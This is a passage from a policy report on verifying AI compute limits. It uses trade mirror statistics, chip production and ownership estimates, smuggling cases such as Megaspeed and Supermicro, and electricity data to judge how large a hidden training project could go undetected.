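where X is the value of exports that the seller's country reports, M is the value of imports that the buyer's country reports, and f is the cost of freight and insurance as a share of the export value. If the importing country leaves freight and insurance out of its figures, f is zero. A large positive D could mean that goods left one country and never entered the other's records.

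de Soyres and colleagues compared the American and Taiwanese figures for July 2025. American import values exclude freight and insurance, so D is simply Taiwan's figure minus the American one.

| HS code | US imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's exports to the US | Difference (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $8.94 billion | $3.86 billion | −$5.08 billion |
| 8471.80 | $1.02 billion | $4.63 billion | +$3.61 billion |
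| 8473.30 | $2.96 billion | $4.79 billion | +$1.83 billion |
| All three | $12.92 billion | $13.28 billion | +$0.36 billion |

The totals differ by less than 3%, but the figures for complete servers differ by more than the cost of the large project's hardware. The most likely reason is that Taiwanese exporters and American importers classify the same products under different codes.

Companies also seem to change which code they use over time, so an analyst who follows a single code could mistake reclassification for a change in trade. Between April and May 2025, American imports from Taiwan under 8471.50 rose from $2.1 billion to $5.9 billion, while those under 8471.80 fell from $3.0 billion to $0.9 billion. Taiwan's exports under 8473.30 rose from $1.0 billion in June to $4.8 billion in July.

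Adding the codes together removes most of this error. From January to July 2025, Taiwan recorded $61.5 billion of exports to the United States under the three codes, still $2.1 billion more than the $59.4 billion of imports the United States recorded. That difference would buy about 46,000 H100s with their servers and networking. Neither government had an obvious reason to hide these shipments, so a verifier should expect differences at least this large between countries that are complying.

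Such differences can have several ordinary causes. Many countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports. If these add 5%, the exporting and importing countries' figures for the large project's hardware would differ by $225 million even if both reported honestly. Differences also arise when goods leave in one month and arrive in the next. Taiwan's figure was $1.1 billion above the American one in December 2024 and $1.4 billion below it in January, which is consistent with some December shipments arriving in January.

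Goods that pass through a third country are harder to match between export and import records. An exporter declares where it is sending the goods, while an importer usually declares where they originated. Taiwan's Customs Administration uses the country of origin for imports, so Taiwan can appear in its own statistics as a source of imports. Suppose a company in Taiwan sends servers made there to a distributor in Singapore, which sells them to a data center in Malaysia. Taiwan records an export to Singapore, but Malaysia records an import from Taiwan. Malaysia's recorded imports from Taiwan then exceed Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia, even though all the declarations are accurate.

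The United States and Canada avoid part of this problem by sharing records. The United States uses Canada's import data, with adjustments, instead of counting its own exports to Canada. For July 2026, the Census Bureau reported $4.9 billion of foreign goods re-exported to Canada, which Canada attributes to their original countries. That figure covers all products, but it indicates how much trade two countries can legitimately attribute to different partners. The arrangement is also a precedent for treaty members exchanging customs data every month. However, it provides no independent data for comparison, because both countries' figures come from the same Canadian declarations.

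A mirror difference is therefore best used as a reason to ask questions. It is more suspicious if it persists in the same direction for many months, appears across all the relevant codes, and is much larger than the usual difference between the two countries.

### Classifying products with a language model

Three codes leave out the transformers, cooling equipment and network cables that a data center also needs. Waugh (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a language model to build a much broader list in *Trade in AI-Related Products*. The model used the ten-digit codes in American trade data and descriptions of the industries that make the products to rate each product's relevance to building and running AI infrastructure as high, medium or low. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) reports that the model rated 645 of the 18,364 codes as high.

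AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025. Their value had grown 73% since 2023, while that of other imports had grown 3%. Mexico and Taiwan each supplied about a quarter of these AI-related imports. Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) notes that computing hardware accounted for roughly half of the total, and electrical, networking and cooling equipment for much of the rest.

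The list is credible partly because products with high and low ratings followed nearly identical trends until early 2024, then diverged sharply. Waugh found similar results after rewording the language model's instructions, and also with a cruder matching method that did not use a language model. Tariffs cannot explain the start of the divergence, which came a year before they rose, but they may have widened it. Horwich gives an effective tariff of 4.5% on AI-relevant goods in 2025, compared with 12.1% on other goods, so some of the weakness in other imports may be unrelated to AI.

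The more serious limitation for a monitor is that the model classifies codes rather than shipments. It rated refined copper cathodes as highly relevant, and imports of them grew by 150%. Data centers use a lot of copper, but so do houses, cars and power grids, and American traders stockpiled it in 2025 because they feared a tariff. Waugh's method counts all of this copper as AI-related.

The published dollar amounts also need care. Horwich puts AI-relevant imports in 2025 at $379 billion, but that is 11% of that year's $3.4 trillion in goods imports, not the reported 23%. The shares and growth rates are safer to use until someone reconciles the figures.

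If only one language model is used, its mistakes may go unnoticed. In *PLAID*, Brockhaus, Hinz and Iodice (2026) had four models independently classify each six-digit product for a different set of product indicators. The same approach could identify AI-related codes on which the models disagree, so that a person could check them. It would not help with a code such as copper, which every model could correctly classify as a product that data centers use.

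Waugh's list is useful for measuring a national building boom, and imports of power and cooling equipment might give early warning of one. The list does not show whether the equipment went to one site or to hundreds.

### Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia

In the spring of 2025, Taiwanese trade figures seemed to show a sharp rise in shipments of AI hardware to Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia had risen from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. An anonymous X user then pointed out an even higher figure for April. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) put the total for the first four months of 2025 at $6.45 billion, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024.

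The servers were suspected of going on to China. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China in October 2023, and shipments to Malaysia began rising sharply that December. Singapore had charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the final users of equipment, in transactions that Fortune reported were worth about $390 million. Bloomberg reported that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. American officials were worried enough to ask Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received.

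Malaysia was also building data centers quickly. Microsoft had announced a $2.2 billion investment there, and TrendForce (2025) lists further projects by Alibaba and the Malaysian company YTL. Buyers had another reason to hurry, because an American rule limiting chip exports to many more countries was due to take effect on May 15. The United States withdrew the rule just before that date, after the orders behind the March and April shipments had been placed. Lennart Heim, an AI and computing researcher who had noticed the March figures, suggested that buyers might be rushing to beat the deadline, or that companies in Malaysia might be processing the hardware before shipping it elsewhere.

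News reports described the shipments as GPU imports, but the figures had no GPU category. Tom's Hardware could see only the four-digit heading in the database of Taiwan's International Trade Administration, so its total combined AI servers with laptops and tablets. Laptops and tablets are unlikely to explain a rise from $3.4 million to $1.87 billion in two years, so most of the increase was probably AI hardware, though the number of AI chips is much less certain.

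Even the value for March 2025 varied between reports. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gave $1.96 billion instead of $1.87 billion, and TrendForce gave $2.40 billion. Taiwan's Customs Administration attributes differences between agencies' figures to currency conversion and rounding, but these could hardly explain a gap of half a billion dollars. The reports probably added up different codes. The choice of codes matters even more for growth rates. A rise of 3,400% to $1.96 billion implies that shipments in March 2023 were worth about $56 million, sixteen times the $3.4 million in the other report.

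Rapid export growth alone is weak evidence of diversion. Taiwan's total exports to Malaysia grew by 90% in 2025, according to ING, while its exports to Mexico grew by 178%. The growth in exports to Mexico attracted less suspicion because Mexico was well known to assemble servers for the American market.

To test for diversion, an investigator would need to know how many servers Malaysia had installed and how many it had sent abroad. Malaysia's export statistics would be of limited help, because a smuggler would not declare the true contents or destination, and a legitimate server factory would also produce large exports. The German foreign policy institute DGAP reports that Chinese manufacturers already send computing hardware to Southeast Asia and on to other parts of the world, which adds more legitimate traffic to the same routes. Later smuggling investigations, including the one into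 the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, relied on evidence about particular buyers.

A complete count of the servers in Malaysia would not show who was using them. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models in local data centers. If the report is correct, the engineers' company trained its models without importing any chips, and Taiwan's export figures would have been the same if a Malaysian company had used the servers.

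### Records of individual shipments

The declaration for a single shipment contains far more detail than the published totals, including the exporter, the buyer, a description of the product, and its quantity and weight. In the Malaysian case, these records could have shown whether the servers went to a data center operator, an electronics factory or a trading company founded a month earlier. They would identify the first buyer, but not necessarily the final one if the servers were resold.

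Customs officers in both countries can read these declarations, but outsiders usually cannot. Data companies sell records of American imports compiled from ships' cargo lists. Importers can ask the government to keep their names out of these lists. The lists also leave out air freight, which is a serious gap because AI servers are so valuable for their weight that companies often send them by plane. Companies also sell similar records for some other countries, but coverage is uneven.

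Weight can partly make up for vague product codes. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg and costs about $340,000 before any discount, or $2,600 per kilogram. An $800 laptop that weighs 2 kg with its packaging costs $400 per kilogram. If a month's shipments under heading 8471 averaged $1,500 per kilogram and contained only these two products, servers would make up half the weight and 87% of the value. Other expensive equipment, such as storage servers full of memory chips, would make an actual estimate less precise. But many customs offices publish weights or quantities alongside values, so an analyst can try this without seeing individual declarations.

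Some countries publish trade data in more detail than national totals. Japan Customs' *Trade Statistics(Search)* lets users break down trade by product, partner country and the customs office that handled the goods. A sudden rise in server imports at one regional airport would be easier to investigate than the same rise in a national total, although the servers might clear customs far from the data center they are bound for.

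Governments can also require records that are more detailed than the HS codes. In July 2025, Malaysia announced that companies would need a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips. In January 2026, the United States imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, with what the law firm Pillsbury calls broad exceptions for domestic uses. To apply such rules, officials have to distinguish AI chips from other computer parts, which they cannot do with the six-digit codes alone. A regulator could use the resulting records even if the statistical office never published them.

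### Merged, hidden and missing figures

A statistical office can hide a shipment without falsifying anything by merging a narrow product code into a broader one, publishing the value without the quantity, or listing the partner country as "not specified". It can also delay the figures or stop publishing them, as Russia did with its detailed trade data in 2022.

Many statistical offices routinely withhold some trade figures to protect companies' business secrets. If only one company imports a product, the published total would reveal its purchases to competitors. This complicates AI monitoring. A big purchase of servers should be very easy to see in a country with a single large data center operator, but confidentiality rules are also most likely to remove the figure there.

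An analyst can sometimes recover part of a hidden figure by subtraction. If a country reports $10 billion of imports under a heading, and the codes it publishes within that heading add up to $7 billion, the hidden codes account for the other $3 billion. This works only while the country still publishes an accurate total. The analyst can also use the trading partner's export figures, unless the partner hides them too.

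Routine changes to product codes can look like attempts to hide trade. The World Customs Organization updates the HS every few years, and countries change their national digits more often. The *Database Usage Guide* from Taiwan's Customs Administration tells users to check whether a product's code changed during the period they are studying. Otherwise, a product can seem to vanish from trade in January when it has only moved to another code.

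### The two reference projects as imports

Using the same cost formula as before, about $3.6 billion of the large project's $4.5 billion of hardware is servers and $0.8 billion is network equipment. Much of the network equipment would enter as telecommunications equipment, outside the three codes in the Federal Reserve note. The small project would import about $36 million of servers. The table compares these amounts with monthly imports. The first three rows use the Federal Reserve's three codes, while the rows for Malaysia cover only computers from Taiwan.

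| Destination and month | Monthly imports | Large project in one month | Large project over 12 months | Small project in one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2025 | $24.3 billion | 15% | 1.2% | 0.15% |
| China and Hong Kong, July 2025 | $9.4 billion | 38% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| European Union, July 2025 | $4.5 billion | 79% | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| Malaysia, April 2025 | $2.7 billion | 131% | 11% | 1.3% |
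| Malaysia, March 2023 | $3.4 million | 1,060 times | 88 times | 11 times |

Whether a project would be noticeable depends on how much imports normally vary. The EU's imports under the three codes changed by $0.2–0.8 billion from one month to the next between January and July 2025. A delivery of $3.6 billion in one month would stand out clearly, but the same amount spread over a year, at $300 million a month, would not.

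American imports vary too much for even the single delivery to stand out. They rose by more than $3 billion in three of those six months, and the changes have since become much larger. In July 2026, the United States imported $61.4 billion of computers and computer accessories, according to the Census Bureau. That was $13.5 billion more than in June, an increase almost four times the value of the large project's servers. These categories are broader than the three codes. EconoTimes reports another rise of $13.3 billion in September. The July figures also included about $100 million of imports from earlier months whose paperwork had arrived late, nearly three times the value of the small project's servers.

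As Malaysia's computer imports from Taiwan grew, the country quickly became an easier place to hide an AI project. In March 2023, even the small project would have multiplied those recorded imports by twelve, but two years later it would have added only about 1%. A developer who wanted to avoid attention would therefore send the hardware to a country that already imported a lot of it.

To convert import values into compute, a monitor needs to know which chips the servers contain, and the best public evidence comes from the companies that make them.

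## Counting the chips made, sold and located

A chip balance compares the AI chips that factories have made with those that a monitor can account for, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. For one country, the balance is

U = P + M − X − R − L

where P is the computing power of the chips the country has made, M and X are its imports and exports, R is the chips it has scrapped, and L is the chips whose owner or location the monitor knows. The remainder, U, is the most computing power the country could be hiding, as long as the other terms are right. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out.

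Suppose a country makes no chips of its own. It has imported 500,000 H100-equivalents, exported 50,000 and scrapped 20,000, and a monitor has located 400,000. That leaves 30,000 unaccounted for, too few for the large reference project but enough for thirty small ones. If smugglers brought in another 25,000 that customs never recorded, an error of only 5% in the import figure, the true number would be 55,000, nearly twice as many. An evader could also report working chips as scrapped, so a verifier would want to watch the chips being destroyed.

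### Estimating production

Chip production is easier to estimate than chip use because few companies are involved in it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three inputs to an AI chip: the logic chip that does the calculation, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds it data, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. TSMC makes the logic chips and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used in the most advanced chip factories. All five companies publish accounts. The finished chips go to far more organizations, which can switch them between tasks without telling anyone.

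Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic chips by dividing TSMC's revenue from its advanced processes by the price of a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Epoch AI uses Micron's statement that the world market was worth $35 billion in 2025.

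Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are better indicators of AI chip production than logic wafers are. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, which are also used in phones and personal computers. Packaging also happens about eight weeks before a chip ships, so a jump in packaging output would give a monitor some warning of a jump in sales.

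These figures are too imprecise to reveal a single project. If 30 H100s fit on one packaging wafer, the large project would need about 3,300 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that between 580,000 and 625,000 wafers of packaging were available for 2025's chips, and the 45,000-wafer gap between those figures is more than thirteen times what the project would need. A monitor can use production estimates only as the total from which to subtract the known chips.

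Estimates for individual products can be badly wrong. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its figure for Trainium2, a chip Amazon designed for its own data centers, from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. It had inferred the earlier figure from one large Amazon project, and changed its model to use volumes Amazon had disclosed.

### Tracing chips to their owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the world's AI chips among the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten used this data to calculate that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips had a known owner. They attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners. They call these units chips, but Epoch AI's totals show that they are H100-equivalents, and one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips counts as roughly two and a half H100s.

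The 15.7 million matches the combined holdings of just seven companies in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | Chip makers' sales, analysts' estimates, capex |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company | 0.85 million | Its own figures for chips and power |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million | Capacity of its data centers |
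| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 million | Sales of chips designed for China, estimates of Huawei's output |
| All others | 3.36 million | Whatever is left |

The first row is the largest and depends heavily on judgment. Nvidia tells investors that its biggest cloud customers provide about half of its data center revenue, but does not publish each one's share. Epoch AI starts with analysts' estimates of the shares, then checks them against capex. For example, analysts gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up less of Meta's capex than the year before, which seemed unlikely during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

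The CoreWeave estimate is much firmer. The company disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024, and it published its capacity every quarter in 2025. Epoch AI used these figures to work out the power used per chip and then the number of chips added. As a check, it calculated that CoreWeave should have earned $4.93 billion from renting out the chips in 2025. The company's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

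The 3.36 million in the last row include the chips of dozens of smaller cloud companies and of national AI projects in countries such as Canada and France. Tesla alone has reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that remainder as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

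That limit is too loose to be much use in enforcing a treaty, because a million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. It is also a guess about the results of future research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had been counting Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under other owners. The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total. The double counting had therefore created a remainder as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's limit.

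Chips in transit can also look like missing chips. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be running in a data center until months later. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, which the ownership figures exclude. Delays matter more when sales grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so a balance for the end of 2025 was badly out of date by the following December.

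A verifier with a complete list of owners would still not know where the chips are. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the 20.2 million. Its later figure of 46% still leaves more than half without a known address. A foreign verifier would have to find the remaining buildings or persuade the other government to let inspectors in.

### Megaspeed and Supermicro

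Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how a balance works for a single buyer. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's data centers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the 50,000 missing processors into about 111,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the large project would need. The gap does not prove that the processors went to China, because some could have been in storage, in transit to a data center, or at a site Nvidia had not catalogued.

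American authorities opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, when American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed its chief executive. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the U.S. Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

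The U.S. Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026 (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls. Singapore's prime minister said the authorities there had found no basis for prosecuting Megaspeed's former chief executive but were still investigating the company (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

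Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count that matched serial numbers to Nvidia's sales records could settle where the 50,000 processors went. It would be more convincing if government inspectors took part, since the law firm works for Megaspeed.

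The alleged scheme at Supermicro, an American server maker, was larger. The Justice Department accused several employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips through a customer that the indictment calls Company-1. The indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that Company-1 could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying, and that most of them went to China through brokers. As with Megaspeed, the evidence includes a mismatch between what a customer bought and what it could have installed. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the allegations became public.

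Taiwan's export totals could not have shown that one customer was buying more servers than it had room for. A verifier without access to sellers' records would have struggled to find either case.

Inspections do not always stop diversion. One broker's $120 million order, for about 2,400 chips, was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, but Epoch AI lists the order among its cases of smuggling.

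### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how much computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The first starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and news investigations, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of that computing power.

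The model then reduces the total to allow for false reports and for chips that never reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers got there, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors. It also reduces the combined total for all cases by about 20%. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been discovered.

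Nobody knows the detection rate. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest rates of 25% and 33%. It considers these crimes better guides than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

A simplified calculation shows how much this choice affects the result. It uses the middle of Epoch AI's range for each of the two big cases, counts the other ten in full, and subtracts 20% from the total. The last column assumes that none of Megaspeed's missing processors reached China.

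| Detection rate | H100-equivalents smuggled | Without Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |
| 25% | 610,000 | 430,000 |
| 33% | 460,000 | 330,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 | 180,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 140,000 |

At a detection rate of 25%, every H100-equivalent in the evidence adds about three to the estimate. If Megaspeed's census found all the missing processors, the estimate would fall by 180,000 H100-equivalents, even though Megaspeed accounts for only about 55,000 of the H100-equivalents counted as smuggled. The method also assumes that undetected smuggling resembles detected smuggling. If a scheme as large as Supermicro's is much easier to catch than a small one, dividing its chip count by 25% adds the equivalent of several similar schemes that may not exist.

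The full model gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents for this method, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers have less reason to hide. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. The model assumes 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. A typical seller might handle 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI raises the upper limit for the months in 2025 when the United States banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. The *Financial Times* had reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in that period, about $400 million of it through one seller. After adding chips that buyers obtain through other channels, the model gives a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

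Combining the two estimates gives 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. The combined range is narrower than either separate range because the model averages random draws from each, so a high draw from one often offsets a low draw from the other. This is reasonable if the two methods have unrelated errors, but both use several of the same news investigations, so the range may be too narrow.

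Two earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated smuggling in 2024, and Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
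| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the difference comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which evidence from both Supermicro and the *Financial Times* supports. The rough agreement between the estimates is less reassuring because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's sales model borrows its structure and several of its ranges from CNAS.

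Smuggling does not add to the world's chips, so the total of 20.2 million must already include the smuggled ones. Epoch AI assumes that the largest American buyers kept the chips they bought, and its figure of 1.12 million for China excludes smuggled chips. The smuggled chips therefore belong among the 3.36 million with other owners. Subtracting the median estimate of smuggled chips leaves 2.7 million, and subtracting the upper estimate leaves 1.8 million.

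More cases have emerged since Epoch AI published its study in April. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* that a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips each, the servers would contain about 7,300 chips, or 7% of the number in the large project.

Changes in American export rules also affect how a monitor should interpret the balance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China. An advanced Nvidia chip found in a Chinese data center may therefore have arrived legally, and a monitor would have to check export licenses before calling it smuggled.

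Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not count these rentals. In April 2026 Epoch AI described them as generally legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since issued an interim rule that brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

### Chips made in China

A chip made in China and installed there never appears in import statistics, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. Official sales of Nvidia chips account for about 400,000 of China's 1.12 million H100-equivalents. Most of the other 720,000 must be Huawei's, enough for seven large projects.

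Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, so Epoch AI infers the number from analysts' estimates and news reports. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sells every chip it produces. If Huawei has been stockpiling chips, the estimate counts them as sold too early. An undeclared stockpile would particularly worry a treaty verifier because it could later equip a data center without any new production.

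Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's rated speed, so 200,000 of them would equal about 150,000 H100s. At that rate, Huawei would need almost five years to produce the equivalent of 720,000 H100s. Either Huawei had obtained many more chips in earlier years, or Kessler's number was too low.

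Finding chip factories is easier than estimating how many chips they make. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret factory cannot currently make frontier AI chips, because the process is too complex and needs too large a site. But a monitor who knows where a factory is and how many wafers it processes still has to estimate its yield, the share of chips that work. From the same number of wafers, a factory with a yield of 60% makes twice as many usable chips as one with a yield of 30%, and the two could look identical from outside.

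Analysts can also estimate chip production from imports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, as new American restrictions were about to cut off supplies. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 875,000 chips, or about 660,000 H100-equivalents if they are as fast as the 910C. One month's imports could therefore support production for a long time after trade stopped. If China made its own HBM, imports would no longer limit production.

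Independent counts of Chinese chips at known sites are still uncertain. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimated number of 910Cs at Huawei's data center in Horinger from 118,000 to 104,700. The lower figure is still more than half of the output Kessler expected for all of 2025. The revision also cut the site's projected computing power by 16%, from 168,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but raised its projected electricity demand by only 1%, to 351 MW.

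## Electricity statistics

A data center needs electricity whether its chips were imported legally, smuggled or made domestically, so power records can cover hardware that trade figures miss. The local utility meters the electricity to bill for it, and statistical agencies collect totals from the utilities.

Electricity use is also more closely tied to computation than spending is. Under the assumptions for the two reference projects, a site performs about 10^18 useful FLOP per kilowatt-hour. The large project would use about 1 terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) over its 290 days, and the small project about 1 gigawatt-hour (GWh, a million kilowatt-hours) over its 29 days. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would use 10 GWh. These figures apply only to H100s, and chips twice as efficient would need half the electricity for the same runs.

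### What agencies publish now

| Series | Finest public detail | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| US hourly grid demand | about 60 grid areas, by hour | an hour or two |
| China's electricity use | broad industries, by month | two to three weeks |
| US electricity sales | state and customer type, by month | about eight weeks |
| Ireland's data centers | national total, by quarter | about seven months after the year ends |
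| US utility sales (Form 861) | utility and customer type, by year | about nine months after the year ends |
| EU data center database | totals by country, by year | operators report by May 15, publication comes later |

The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects most U.S. electricity statistics. EIA (2025) describes ten electric power surveys, some annual, some monthly and one daily. Form 861 is the most useful for finding a single site, because the EIA publishes each utility's sales, revenue and number of customers under the utility's name. But the form sorts customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation. A data center usually counts as commercial, along with shops and offices.

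Customer counts can partly make up for this. An average American commercial customer uses roughly 75 megawatt-hours a year, so the large project, running all year, would use as much electricity as 17,000 such customers. If a utility's commercial sales jumped by that amount while it gained only a handful of customers, one very large user would be the obvious explanation.

The hourly figures come from balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply and demand on each part of the grid. They are by far the fastest official record covered so far, but they don't divide demand by type of customer, and some balancing authorities cover very large areas.

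Ireland has one of the few official series for data centers alone. Its Central Statistics Office compiles it from meter readings supplied by the company that runs the local distribution network. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. They used about 7,000 GWh in 2024, about 630 GWh more than in 2023. A large project that ran all year would use 1,270 GWh, twice that increase, so it would be very hard to miss. But the office publishes only once a year, so the first quarter's figure is about 16 months old when it appears. Irish law also forbids the office to release figures that identify a company.

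The European Union requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, along with floor area, water use and other details. The small project's servers draw about 1.3 MW, so a building that housed only them would have to report. The EU publishes only national and EU-wide totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection are exempt, and a government could use this exemption to keep a secret program out of the database. Operators report each calendar year by the following May 15, so electricity used on January 1 reaches the database up to 499 days later.

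China's National Energy Administration publishes the country's electricity use each month for agriculture, industry, services and households. It sometimes adds a growth rate for information transmission, software and IT services, a sector that combines data centers with telephone networks and ordinary offices. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's data center in Horinger will reach 351 MW, at which it would use about 3 TWh a year, or 0.03% of the national total. The site would be easier to detect in provincial figures, but would still account for only about 0.6% of electricity use in Inner Mongolia, where Horinger lies, which uses very roughly 500 TWh a year.

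### How large a load would stand out

A steady load of 10 MW uses 87.6 GWh in a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. The smallest steady load that would stand out in an area's figures is

P = s × E / 8,760

where E is the area's annual electricity use and s is the share of it that analysts cannot explain by weather, economic growth and other known causes. The table assumes that s is 1%. American consumption of about 4,000 TWh follows from Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), which puts data centers' use in 2023 at 176 TWh, or 4.4% of the total. The utility in the last row is hypothetical.

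| Area | Annual use | 10 MW | Large project (145 MW) | 1 GW | Smallest visible load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,000 TWh | 0.0009% | 0.013% | 0.09% | 11,000 MW |
| United States | 4,000 TWh | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 4,600 MW |
| Ireland | 32 TWh | 0.3% | 4% | 27% | 37 MW |
| Small utility | 5 TWh | 1.8% | 25% | 175% | 6 MW |

Thirty or more large projects could go undetected in national totals for the United States or China, but a project one-twentieth the size of a large one could be detectable in a small utility's accounts. The small reference project would be undetectable in every row, since its 1 GWh is 0.02% of even the small utility's annual sales.

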